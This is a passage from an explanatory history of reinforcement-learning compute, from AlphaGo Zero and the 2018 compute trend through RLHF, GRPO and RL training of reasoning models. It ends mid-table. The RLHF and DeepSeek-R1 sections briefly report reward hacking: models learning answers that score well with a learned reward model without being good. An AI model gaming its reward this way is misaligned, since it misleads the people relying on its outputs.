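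Berner and colleagues also measured how much of the compute had gone into working out the final set-up. During the ten months, they had changed the program or the game more than 20 times, carrying the old network over each time. Afterwards they trained a new network from scratch with the final set-up. This run took 150 petaflop/s-days, about a fifth of the original, and its network won more than 98% of its games against the original network. Two runs of the same method can therefore differ fivefold in compute, even when the smaller run produces the stronger network. OpenAI could not have done the smaller run first, because it developed the final set-up during the original run.

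DeepMind's AlphaStar played StarCraft II, another fast strategy game with hidden information, and reached Grandmaster level, the top tier of the game's public ranking. Berner and colleagues include it among projects that had matched or slightly exceeded the scale of their own. AlphaStar trained in a league instead of through simple self-play. Some agents in the league specialised in beating particular others and so exposed those opponents' weaknesses. AlphaStar is good evidence that RL can work in rich games, but it did not learn from self-play alone. It also learned from human replays, which guided choices such as the order in which to construct buildings.

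### The first RL scaling curves

The ratings of AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero rose steeply at first, then improved little over long stretches of late training. Some of the early steepness comes from the rating scale. Berner and colleagues, who saw a similar early rise in Dota 2, point out that a given rating gain always represents the same improvement in the odds of winning, and that it is easier to start beating a bad player consistently than a good one. It is also impossible to tell from a single run whether the flattening comes from the method, the size of the network or the game itself.

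To separate these, researchers needed many runs at different scales, which was practical only in small games. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models to play Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. He used boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and saved 2,800 snapshots during training. Each run followed an S-curve, from random play up to a plateau. An existing program can play perfectly on these boards, so Jones could tell that the highest plateau was perfect play rather than a limit of his method.

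He then took the best rating that any model had reached with each amount of compute. Between random and perfect play, this rating rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute, gaining about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase. A player with twice as much training compute as its opponent won roughly two-thirds of the time. Jones noticed that the odds are the same in a simple game where each player draws random numbers in proportion to their compute and the highest number wins. He wondered whether training might amount to collecting a pool of strategies in proportion to compute, but he acknowledged that the matching odds might be a coincidence.

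The frontier showed no sudden jumps that might have marked a key insight. The game's difficulty also rose smoothly, with each extra row and column multiplying the compute needed for perfect play by seven. A developer whose compute grew tenfold a year could therefore master a board one row and column larger about every ten months, so here too, exponential growth in compute produces linear progress.

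Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found log-linear curves for AlphaZero in two other games, Connect Four and Pentago. They also showed that these curves look quite different on another vertical axis. The Elo system assumes that each player has a strength, γ, and that a player's chance of winning is their share of the two players' combined strength. A rating is just the logarithm of this number:

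r = 400 · log₁₀ γ

If Elo rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, a player's strength γ must grow as a power of compute, γ ∝ C^α. Neumann and Gros measured an α of 0.55 in both games. When compute grows exponentially, a player's Elo rating therefore rises linearly while γ grows exponentially, and both measures predict the same results.

The returns differed a good deal between games. An α of 0.55 means 220 Elo points for a tenfold increase in compute, enough to win 78% of games against the weaker version. Jones's 500 points in Hex would mean winning 95%. Neumann and Gros could not explain the gap, which might come from the games or the design of the networks. They put more weight on the existence of a power law than on its exponent. Such a law is still useful within one game because, as *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes, it lets developers work out in advance how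 much compute a given level of play will take.

Neumann and Gros also offer an explanation for why DeepMind's curves flattened at the end. In their games, a fixed amount of compute was best used to train a larger network and stop long before it had finished improving. If the same held for Go, chess and shogi, DeepMind's networks were up to 100 times too small for the compute used on them. That is a large extrapolation from Connect Four, and smaller networks have the advantage of faster search. But if it is right, the curves flattened because of how DeepMind divided its compute, and RL still had room to improve.

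### Trading training for search

A Hex program can also play better by searching more before each move, which uses inference compute. Jones measured the tradeoff between training and inference compute on the 9×9 board. Each tenfold increase in training compute reduced the search needed for the same level of play by a factor of about 15, down to a minimum of a single position.

For example, suppose a program was trained with 10¹⁶ operations and searches 450 positions per move. With 10¹⁷ operations of training, it would need to search only 450 / 15 = 30 positions. The extra training uses 9 × 10¹⁶ operations. Evaluating a position takes about 500,000 operations with a network that Jones found big enough for perfect play, so searching 420 fewer positions saves 2.1 × 10⁸ operations per move. The operations saved match those used for the extra training after about 430 million moves, or some 14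 million games at 30 moves each.

For a single match, then, more search takes far less compute than more training. More training is the better use of compute for a program that will play millions of games. Jones had expected training compute to be much harder to replace. He came to think that search is so efficient because it has to improve play in only one position, while training has to improve it in every position.

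The rate at which search can substitute for training is specific to Hex and would be different elsewhere. In Atari games, MuZero gained little from search and nothing beyond about 100 simulations per move, so extra search could not have made up for much missing training.

### The 2017 dispute

Within days of DeepMind's announcement, AlphaGo Zero became evidence in an older argument between Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson over whether one AI system could improve so fast that it overtakes the rest of the world, a scenario they called "FOOM". Yudkowsky thought this plausible. Hanson expected AI to advance as many companies gradually built up knowledge and specialised parts, so that no single project could get far ahead. He had argued in *How Different AGI Software*, an earlier post about progress in Go, that big leaps from one innovation are rare and that most of the value comes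 from many small ones.

Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, argues that the new program was evidence against Hanson's position. DeepMind discarded the knowledge of Go that people had built up over centuries and got a stronger player. The company had pulled far ahead of everyone else with a simpler design than its previous one. Go programs had also gone from losing to professionals to far surpassing them in about two years, without any AI improving its own design. He thought that such fast progress without self-improvement made sudden gains in more general abilities more plausible.

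Hanson replied that the dispute was about breadth. FOOM would need one system to outdo the rest of the world across a range of tasks about as broad as the economy. Computer science already had simple, general tools with superhuman abilities, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and none had led to general intelligence. Most useful software is a complicated combination of many tools. He regarded AlphaGo Zero as one more good tool, and so as weak evidence about how many more tools general intelligence would require.

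In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson says that examples of large, lumpy innovations that greatly improved a system's performance would count as evidence against his view. AlphaGo Zero looks like such an innovation within Go, so his case depends on Go being narrow. AlphaZero weakened that case slightly two months later by mastering three games with one method, but three board games are still a very small part of the economy.

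Later developments favored Yudkowsky on the power of simple designs, since language models became general with fairly simple architectures and a great deal of compute. Hanson's estimate that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates of progress now looks far too long. However, AlphaGo Zero's success without accumulated human knowledge did not carry over to language models, which got their breadth from an enormous quantity of human writing.

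### Rules, simulation and a clear winner

Yudkowsky acknowledged that Go is a closed system in which a program can learn everything by playing itself. This is possible because the rules are exact, games can be simulated freely, and each game has a clear winner. Later game programs show how much each of these features matters.

MuZero learned to plan without being given the exact rules and was as strong as AlphaZero. It still needed a real game to play in, which supplied the legal moves in the current position and the result at the end.

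Fast simulation was harder to do without. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in the three days of learning that Yudkowsky contrasts with centuries of human play. That is about as many as 27 people would play in their lifetimes if each played ten games a day for 50 years. It is far more practice than any one player gets, though far less than humanity as a whole has had. AlphaGo Zero could play that many games in three days because a simulated game of Go requires only computation. If each attempt took a day in the real world and a company could run 1,000 at once, 4.9 million attempts would take more than 13 years.

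Reusing old data can reduce how much a program needs to play. MuZero's main Atari results took 20 billion frames per game, equal to more than ten years of continuous play. A version that went back over its old games with its latest network used only 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play, and still reached a median of 731% of the human score. In early training on Dota 2, however, using each piece of data two or three times slowed learning by about half, and using it eight times could prevent the program from becoming competent.

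A clear winner may be the hardest of the three to replace. A computer can score a finished game of Go instantly and without error, but even with automatic scoring, Dota 2 needed extra rewards and MuZero failed at *Montezuma's Revenge*. A business plan or a scientific theory may have no result for years, and experts may disagree about whether it succeeded. Such work also lacks an opponent that automatically improves along with the learner. Berner and colleagues were optimistic about how far their methods would generalise, but they had in mind two-sided contests that a computer can simulate hundreds of thousands of times in parallel. Mathematics and programming lack the opponent, but a computer can often check the answer, so they became the natural place to try RL on language models.

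## 2018–2023: The first exponential in training compute

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (May 2018) included the best-known early chart of training compute. It showed that compute in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. Under Moore's law, the rule of thumb that computing power doubles every two years, it would have grown sevenfold. The 300,000-fold increase is from AlexNet, the image classifier that made deep neural networks popular in 2012, to AlphaGo Zero.

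Most of the systems on the chart did not use RL, and by 2020 the largest training runs were for models that learned by predicting text. The chart therefore does not show the start of an exponential rise in RL compute that continues to the present, though it is easy to read it that way because AlphaGo Zero learned entirely by RL.

### Fifteen systems and a fitted line

OpenAI plotted 15 well-known systems that had used a lot of compute for their time and had enough published detail to estimate how much. Most classified images, recognised speech or translated text. Five used RL: DeepMind's early Atari player DQN, a system that designed neural networks, OpenAI's first Dota 2 program, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero.

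The chart's unit is the petaflop/s-day, which is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations. Where possible, OpenAI counted the operations directly. AlexNet, for example, needs about 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps to classify an image. Each step is two operations, and learning from an image takes about three times as much arithmetic as classifying it. Training went through 1.2 million images 90 times, for a total of about 0.0054 petaflop/s-days.

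Where a paper gave too little detail for this, OpenAI multiplied the number of chips by their rated speed, the training time and the share of that speed it thought they had achieved, usually a third. AlexNet trained on two GPUs for five or six days, which gives

2 × 0.00158 petaflop/s × 5.5 days × 0.33 ≈ 0.0057 petaflop/s-days

The two results are close. OpenAI aimed only to be right within a factor of two or three, which is good enough for a chart that covers more than five powers of ten.

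Faster chips explain only a small part of the growth. OpenAI attributed most of it to researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. Most results from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight GPUs, and large projects in the next two years used 10 to 100. After that, Google's TPUs and methods that split the work across more chips made even larger training runs possible.

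### What AlphaGo Zero did to the slope

*Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) puts AlphaGo Zero's training compute at 1,860 petaflop/s-days. That is about 18.3 doublings above AlexNet in 61 months, or one every 3.3 months, so a line through only those two systems has almost exactly the published slope.

Training compute for the other systems was also growing quickly, however. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) found that compute doubled every 3.7 months across 31 systems from the same period. Without seven unusually large systems, a group starting with AlphaGo, the doubling time rose to 4.5 months, which lowers growth from about 9.5× a year to 6.3×. The two estimates have wide, overlapping margins, but they suggest that DeepMind's Go programs raised a growth rate that was already high.

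AlphaGo Zero mattered more as a starting point for forecasts. The fitted line passed well below it. In *AI and Compute*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn and Musser (2022) calculate that the line had reached 20,000 petaflop/s-days by May 2020. Going back 31 months at the same slope gives about 36 petaflop/s-days in October 2017, when AlphaGo Zero came out. AlphaGo Zero had used about 50 times that much.

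### Five more years

OpenAI thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop soon. Its chief technology officer, Greg Brockman, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the company expected the trend to continue for another five years on proven hardware. At one doubling every 3.4 months, five years would bring 17.6 doublings, or about a 200,000-fold increase.

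| Compute | Operations | Compared with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero plus five years of the trend (October 2022) | 3 × 10²⁸ | 1,600 times as much |
| Fitted line plus five years of the trend (October 2022) | 6 × 10²⁶ | 30 times as much |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 2 × 10²⁵ | – |

Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* is the source of the estimate for GPT-4, OpenAI's language model. Both ways of extending the trend give figures that are far too high. Even in mid-2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, had used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, slightly less than the fitted line implied for 2022.

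### Why the line had to break

Within two months, Carey pointed out that the main problem was cost. On OpenAI's trend, the compute used in the largest run grew tenfold in a little under a year, while the price of a given amount of compute had been falling tenfold only every 4 to 12 years. He concluded that the cost of the largest project would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.

Carey estimated very roughly that AlphaGo Zero had cost $10 million, including preliminary experiments. A company willing to spend $20 billion on one project, about the whole annual research budget of Amazon or Google, could keep up with the trend for 3.5 to 4.5 years. The US government could keep up for five to six years if it spent 1% of GDP, as it once did on the Manhattan Project. (An error in Carey's formula makes these periods a few months too long.) New hardware that made compute another thousand times cheaper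 would add only three or four years.

Lohn and Musser repeated the calculation in 2022 with Google's cloud prices, at about $450 per petaflop/s-day. If the trend continued, a single training run would cost more than US GDP by June 2026. If the compute a dollar buys doubled every two years, that date would move only to May 2027. Because the growth is exponential, even a large error in the price would have a limited effect on the date. If the true price were a thousand times lower, training would reach the same cost after ten more doublings, or 34 months.

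Hardware was a limit as well as money. Lohn and Musser estimated that about 35 million AI chips went into data centres each year. By the end of 2025, a training run on the trend line would have needed every such chip in the world for three years. Large models also no longer fitted on one chip. A single copy of Megatron-Turing NLG, a 2021 language model, took up 280 GPUs, which had to keep passing results to each other. Lohn and Musser considered the resulting congestion arguably the main obstacle to larger models.

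By then, the trend had probably already broken. OpenAI's language model GPT-3, released in May 2020, took about 3,600 petaflop/s-days to train, less than a fifth of what the trend implied and only about twice as much as AlphaGo Zero. Lyzhov (2021), in *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, counted less than one doubling in the compute of the largest runs between 2018 and 2021, compared with about ten in the three years before. Staying on trend in 2021 would have required a run with roughly 100 times the compute of GPT-3.

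Lohn and Musser expected compute to keep growing, but more slowly, with progress coming increasingly from better algorithms and specialised applications. They were right that growth would fall below OpenAI's trend line. But a year later, GPT-4 used more than 60 times as much compute as GPT-3, so compute could still increase a great deal at a slower rate.

### Good news or bad news?

OpenAI presented the trend as a reason to prepare for systems far beyond those of 2018. Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, argued that the same data could support the opposite conclusion. If the progress up to 2018 had taken more compute than people thought, then each increase in compute had produced less progress than they thought. And if compute had been growing that fast, it would also reach its limits sooner.

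Suppose a benchmark score rises by 10 points a year and returns to compute are log-linear, as in the formula given earlier. An observer who thinks compute is growing 4× a year will infer that a tenfold increase is worth 16.6 points. If compute is really growing 10× a year, a tenfold increase is worth only 10 points. If growth then slows to the pace of Moore's law, about 1.4× a year, the expected gain is 1.5 points a year, not the 2.5 implied by the observer's original estimate.

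Garfinkel noted that people usually see it as a bad sign when a field's spending rises much faster than its results, as in drug research. He wanted a clear reason to treat AI differently. One possible reason was that AI might become far more capable once it had about as much compute as a human brain. *On AI and Compute*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, agrees that the trend would soon stop but asks whether compute might pass the brain's before then.

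Carey had tried to estimate such a threshold. By the middle estimate he used, simulating a brain for the 18 years of a human childhood would take about 7 million petaflop/s-days, or 6 × 10²⁶ operations, close to the figure for Grok 4. By the lowest estimate, it would take 200 petaflop/s-days, and AlphaGo Zero had already used nine times that amount to learn only Go. Carey's comparison assumed that the AI would have similar data and a learning algorithm as efficient as the brain's, so compute alone could not determine where the threshold was.

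Garfinkel's reasoning about returns is sound if the returns stay the same. He expected a slowdown, with AI's abilities still disappointing when it came, unless something major changed. The major change came when developers moved their compute to language models, where it produced a much wider range of abilities than it had in games. No one could have predicted that wider range from past returns on compute in Go or image classification.

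### Redrawing the trend

Sevilla and colleagues had a much larger sample than OpenAI, 123 notable systems from 1952 to 2022. Training compute doubled about every 20 months until 2010 and about every six months after that. They also saw a separate group of very large systems emerge in late 2015, beginning with AlphaGo. These systems used 10 to 100 times as much compute as the rest, but their compute doubled more slowly, about every ten months.

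Whether there were really two trends is debatable. Sevilla and colleagues first picked out the large systems by eye and then chose a statistical cut-off that selected them, and they said they were not confident in the distinction. The data also fit a single trend that slowed after 2017. They preferred two trends because a few companies had suddenly begun to spend far more. Rough public estimates put AlphaGo Zero at $35 million, AlphaStar at $12 million and GPT-3 at only $4.6 million. (Carey's lower figure for AlphaGo Zero assumes that Google paid much less for its own chips than its cloud customers did.)

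In their main analysis, Sevilla and colleagues counted AlphaGo Zero and its immediate predecessor, AlphaGo Master, among the large systems. A separate analysis covered only systems that set a new record for compute, and they left both programs out of one version of it. The two had raised the record so high that several later systems fell short of it. Without them, the number of record-setters since 2016 rose from seven to nine, and the points lay much closer to a straight line.

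Epoch AI made the same choice in 2024, when it looked at the ten largest training runs at any given time. Their compute grew 4.2× a year after 2018 with the two AlphaGo programs excluded, and 3.3× with them included. Epoch AI said it excluded them because they were game-playing systems and had used most of their compute to simulate games. That is reasonable for a forecast of language models, but it removes two of the largest early RL runs from the record, so the resulting trend line can't show how RL compute grew.

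Epoch AI chose 4–5× a year as the best summary of growth in training compute and tested it by projecting from GPT-3 to March 2023. Growth of 4× a year gives 1 × 10²⁵ operations and 5× gives 3 × 10²⁵, and Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 falls between the two. The test used past data and was not a forecast, but the 4–5× range is consistent with Epoch AI's current figure of 5× a year, which is about half the rate in OpenAI's chart.

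### From games to text

In 2017, when AlphaGo Zero appeared, the forerunners of the language models that would overtake it in training compute were still tiny. The current online version of OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* has an appendix of important results that needed little compute. It includes the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the neural network design behind GPT-3, at 0.089 petaflop/s-days. Three years later, GPT-3 used about 40,000 times as much. According to Epoch AI, language models caught up with the largest systems of any kind around mid-2020.

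One advantage of pretraining over RL was its much denser learning signal. The model has to predict every token of a text, and the text supplies the right answer each time. If a model gave the correct next token a probability of one in eight, seeing that token provides three bits of information. At that rate, a 1,000-token passage provides 3,000 bits, while a win or loss at the end of a 1,000-step game provides at most one. AlphaGo Zero got a denser signal by learning from a search at every move, but nobody had a comparable search for writing an essay.

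Pretraining also doesn't require a simulator or a definition of winning. Billions of pages of text already exist, so nearly all the compute can go into learning from them rather than generating attempts.

The third advantage is that the resulting skills transfer widely. OpenAI Five could play only Dota 2, but GPT-3 learned to write passable program code and simple music although, as Lohn and Musser point out, nobody had explicitly trained it to. Gwern wrote in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that the benefits of size had continued, although most people, himself included, had expected them to run out. Transfer also made the next, larger run easier to justify, because a company can sell access to a general language model, while a champion Go program brings publicity.

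The main drawback of learning from human text is that imitation makes it hard to surpass humans, a limit AlphaGo Zero had already exposed in Go. A PyTorch guide to training language models compares imitation to studying Magnus Carlsen's chess games, which can bring a student up to Carlsen's level but not beyond it. The analogy is a little too strict for a model that learns from millions of people and can combine what they know. Still, the limit gave developers a reason to return to RL once pretraining had given them a capable model to start from.

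### RL from human feedback

Developers continued to use RL on language models during this period. In RL from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of a model's answers and choose the better one. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices, then use its scores to train the language model with RL. Lockwood describes the data as records of a prompt, a response and a score, such as 0.86 for an explanation of how air scatters blue light. OpenAI used this method to turn a model that continued any text into ChatGPT, which answered questions.

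RLHF needed little compute because it mostly taught models how to use abilities they already had. Further training also stopped helping fairly quickly. A reward model only imitates human judgement, and it is least reliable on answers unlike the ones people compared in its training data. If training goes on too long, the language model learns to write answers that score well but aren't good, so more compute makes the result worse.

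GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in its network. Pretraining takes about six operations per parameter for each piece of text, so the 3 × 10²³ operations used to pretrain GPT-3 correspond to about 300 billion pieces. A hypothetical RLHF run using a million answers of 500 pieces each would process 500 million pieces. Even at three times the arithmetic per piece, it would take only 0.5% as much compute as pretraining.

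### Why RL on language models took time

A timeline of the field in the newsletter Interconnects sums up 2023 as "doubt of RL". By then, the basic methods were years old and language models were already useful. Julian Schrittwieser attributes the delay to RL's feedback loops and the difficulty of keeping training stable.

In pretraining, the data don't depend on the model. If an update makes the model slightly worse, the next batch of text is just as good and helps correct the mistake. In RL, the model generates its own training data, so a bad update leads to worse attempts, which can lead to another bad update, and a run that seemed stable may collapse. AlphaGo Zero also trained on its own games, but the exact result of each game helped limit this problem. A language model trained with a learned reward model had a much weaker safeguard.

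The starting model also has to succeed sometimes, or there is nothing to reinforce. If it solves a problem once in 10,000 tries, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds is about 0.16%, and nearly all the compute is wasted. If it solves the problem once in ten tries, the chance is 81%. Better pretraining can therefore make RL practical without any change to the RL method, which may be another reason large-scale RL returned only in 2024.

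### A gap in the RL curve

For game-playing systems, Sevilla and colleagues found no consistent trend. Their central estimate was a doubling every 4.5 months, but the margin of error included both a doubling every three years and a decline. Individual runs look just as irregular. AlphaGo Zero used about 1.6 × 10²³ operations in 2017, and OpenAI Five used less than half of that in 2019. The RL stage of DeepSeek-R1, in 2025, took about 6 × 10²³, less than four times as much as AlphaGo Zero more than seven years earlier. OpenAI's 2018 trend would have implied an increase of about 50 million times over the same period.

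DeepSeek-R1 was probably not the largest RL run of its day, and companies rarely publish how much compute they use for RL. But an undisclosed run would have to be enormous to put RL back on that trend line. RL compute did not follow one unbroken exponential from AlphaGo to the reasoning models. It jumped in 2016 and 2017, then stalled while growth in compute shifted to pretraining. The rapid growth after 2024 began from a low base, when pretraining runs already used far more compute than any RL run had.

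## 2024–2026: Reinforcement learning in language models

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, the model that made large-scale RL on language models famous. The announcement included charts of o1's scores rising with RL compute, but the compute axis had no amounts on it. Most public knowledge of this kind of training comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose report *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the algorithm, the settings and the cost.

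The method is RL on verifiable rewards. Developers collect problems whose answers a program can check, let the model attempt each one several times, and train it towards the attempts that pass. The correct answer to a sum stays fixed throughout training, whereas a learned reward model, as used in RLHF, becomes easier to fool as training goes on.

### Inside a training step

DeepSeek uses an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which it introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). At each step, the model writes a group of answers to each question in a batch, choosing its words partly at random so that the answers differ. A program then scores the answers. In mathematics, the model has to put its final result in a box, and the program compares it with the known answer. For programming problems, the program runs the model's code on test cases. DeepSeek also rewarded R1 for keeping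 its reasoning and its answer in separate marked sections.

GRPO then compares each answer's reward, r, with those of the other answers to the same question:

A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

The result, A, is called the advantage. Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, so their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. The training algorithm makes every token in the correct answers more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to their advantages.

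This is close to the policy gradient that DeepMind used for AlphaGo, with the advantage in place of the +1 or −1 for a win or a loss. It is crude in the same way, because training reinforces a mistake in the middle of a solution if the final answer is right. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version that scores each reasoning step, but that requires a learned model to judge the steps. For reasoning problems in R1, DeepSeek scored the final answer, the format and how consistently the model kept to one language, but not the individual steps.

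Because GRPO compares each answer with the rest of its group, a correct answer gets a larger advantage on a hard question. If only one answer in 16 is correct, its advantage is +3.87. If 15 are correct, each gets +0.26, and the wrong answer gets −3.87. PPO, an older algorithm, compares the reward with a prediction from a second network, which is usually about as large as the model itself. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves a lot of memory and compute.

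Two further terms limit how far a single update can move the model. The first removes the incentive to make a token more likely once its probability has risen by a set factor. The second adds a small penalty for drifting from an earlier copy of the model. DeepSeek set both loosely for R1. In the first RL stage, a token's probability could rise elevenfold before the limit applied, and DeepSeek replaced the earlier copy with the latest model every 400 steps. DeepSeek found that a lower limit on the rise in probability could make the model worse, while a higher one could make training unstable.

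### Fixed problems instead of an opponent

DeepSeek first tried this method without combining it with others, in a model called R1-Zero. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 answers each, and training ran for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million answers. By comparison, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its shorter training run. R1-Zero's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

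The "Zero" in R1-Zero recalls AlphaGo Zero and means that DeepSeek showed the model no worked solutions between pretraining and RL. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, R1-Zero started from a pretrained base model, DeepSeek-V3, which had learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of text, including a great deal of mathematics and code.

In self-play, the opponent improves along with the learner, so games stay close and their results informative. A language model trained on a fixed set of problems has no opponent, and the problems get easier as it improves. If the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a popular variant of GRPO that filters out such groups. With 16 answers per group, a problem the model solves half the time almost always produces a mix of right and wrong answers, but one it solves 99% of the time does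 so only about 15% of the time.

Developers therefore have to keep supplying harder problems. DeepSeek now generates many of them automatically, using pipelines that write tasks with reference solutions, build simulated environments, and adjust the difficulty, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). DeepSeek kept the training algorithm unchanged and credits the better tasks and environments with essentially all of the gains from this stage. This is the company's own assessment, but it is consistent with how GRPO works, since the algorithm can't learn from problems that are too easy or too hard for the model.

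The third difference from AlphaGo Zero is that language models are usually trained without tree search. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations before every move and learned from the result of each search. R1-Zero wrote each answer straight through and got its reward at the end. Increasingly, it did some of the work of a search in its text by trying an approach, checking it and starting again. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common during training. "Wait" was almost absent early on and became much more frequent after step 8,000. DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length at step 8,200, which may explain part of that rise.

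R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make the finished R1, DeepSeek added training on worked examples and a second RL stage, which also covered writing and general questions. No program can check an essay, so DeepSeek scored these tasks with learned reward models, which it used only in the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps. When it trained against the reward model for helpfulness, the reward kept rising while the language model's performance on programming contests fell. DeepSeek also did little RL on software engineering because testing each attempt took too long.

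### Longer attempts

By 2026, developers were running RL on long coding tasks too. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on two models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes steps with 16 attempts at each of 1,568 problems, about 25,000 in total. Each attempt averages 110,000 to 150,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. One step therefore uses 2.7 to 3.7 billion tokens, at least 80 times as many as R1-Zero would have produced in a step if every answer had reached the length limit.

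For the larger model, writing the attempts took 43.8% of the RL cost, learning from them took 43.5%, and grading them took 12.7%. AlphaZero had used 5,000 chips to play games and only 64 to learn from them, since it ran a search before every move. The language model runs no such search, so its writing and learning costs are much closer. Learning from a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as writing it, so the nearly equal costs suggest that chips do only about a third as much arithmetic per dollar when writing as when learning. The model writes one token at a time, which leaves much of each chip idle.

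Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes that chips reach 5–20% of their peak speed during RL, compared with 15–35% during pretraining. A run that spends equal chip time on both stages may therefore do half as many operations in RL as in pretraining.

### Reconstructing the amounts

DeepSeek-R1 is the best-documented early case. Epoch AI estimated that its RL took 6 × 10²³ operations, a fifth of the pretraining compute of its base model, DeepSeek-V3, assuming that the model had generated about 2 trillion tokens. DeepSeek has since disclosed that it used 101,000 GPU-hours for R1-Zero and 41,000 for R1, which would cost $284,000 at $2 an hour. DeepSeek-V3 reportedly took 2.8 million GPU-hours, a figure that *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) finds consistent with standard formulas for training cost. RL therefore took about 5%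 as much chip time as pretraining.

The older estimate now looks far too high. At full speed and ordinary 16-bit precision, DeepSeek's chips could have done only about 5 × 10²³ operations in the disclosed time. At 5–20% of peak speed, they would have done 0.3–1 × 10²³, or 1–3% of the operations in pretraining. The published settings also suggest a lower figure, since they limit R1-Zero's 5.3 million answers to a total of about 0.2 trillion tokens.

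The earlier comparisons with game-playing programs used 6 × 10²³, so the correction changes them. R1's RL probably took less compute than AlphaGo Zero (1.6 × 10²³ operations) and roughly as much as OpenAI Five (6.7 × 10²²). Public figures show no growth in RL compute between 2017 and R1's release in January 2025.

Other developers used an even smaller share of their compute for RL. Nvidia disclosed 140,000 GPU-hours for the RL stage of Llama-Nemotron Ultra, almost the same as DeepSeek, but its base model had taken much more compute to train, so RL came to less than 1% of pretraining. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning went through 90 steps of RL, each with eight attempts at each of 64 problems. At about 10,000 tokens per attempt, Epoch AI estimates that this took 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than 0.01% of pretraining. Both models still scored well, but they had first been trained on reasoning generated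 by other companies' models, R1 in Nvidia's case and o3-mini in Microsoft's. The RL figures for the two models therefore leave out some of the RL that contributed to their scores, because it was done at those other companies.

The only public compute figure for o1 and o3 is that o3 used ten times as much as o1, and Epoch AI inferred that this refers to RL compute. One reason is that the earliest version of o1 on OpenAI's chart scores about 25% on AIME with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute, which would hardly be possible if the axis included pretraining. Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), suggests as an illustration that RL added 1% to pretraining compute for o1 and 10% for o3. Epoch AI's comparison of o1 with R1, which had similar scores, gives similar proportions. If o1's RL took 10²³ operations, o3's took 10²⁴, and Ord puts pretraining at the time at about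 10²⁵. These guesses happen to agree, but any of them could be wrong by a factor of ten. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) also treats RL as a small part of the training compute of both models.

Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2025 that every company was still spending little on RL, and that going from $100,000 to $1 million was enough for huge gains. He expected companies to quickly raise their spending to hundreds of millions of dollars. xAI appears to have reached that level within six months. Its *Grok 4* (2025) describes RL "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, with more than ten times as much compute as before. A chart at the launch showed pretraining and RL as bars of about the same size. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations and cost around $500 million, so RL would account for some 2 ×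 10²⁶ operations and up to $250 million.

Other claims at the launch are harder to use. R&D World reports that Elon Musk described a tenfold increase in training from Grok 2 to Grok 3 and another from Grok 3 to Grok 4. If Grok 4's RL compute only equalled its pretraining compute, a tenfold increase in total compute would have required pretraining to grow about fivefold. The second tenfold increase more likely refers to RL alone, as xAI's own post describes it. xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba also said the company had used ten times more RL compute than any rival, but rivals don't publish their figures.

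Ord infers that GPT-5, released in August 2025, used about ten times as much RL compute as o3. His indirect evidence is that o3 needed about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5 on two benchmarks, just as o1 had needed about three times as many to match o3. Better training problems or a better algorithm could have produced the same gap without more compute.

The clearest disclosures of 2026 come from Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) reports 20 times as much RL as for the previous version, on the same base model, and more compute after pretraining than during it. Cursor then switched its base model to Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, 85% of Composer 2.5's total compute went into Cursor's additional training and RL, 5.7 times as much as went into all earlier training. Some of this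 was further pretraining, so the ratio for RL alone is lower. A high ratio is also much easier to reach when starting from another company's model that took relatively little compute to train.

| Model | RL compute or cost | RL relative to pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| o1 (2024) | Perhaps 10²³ operations (inferred) | Perhaps 1% (inferred) |
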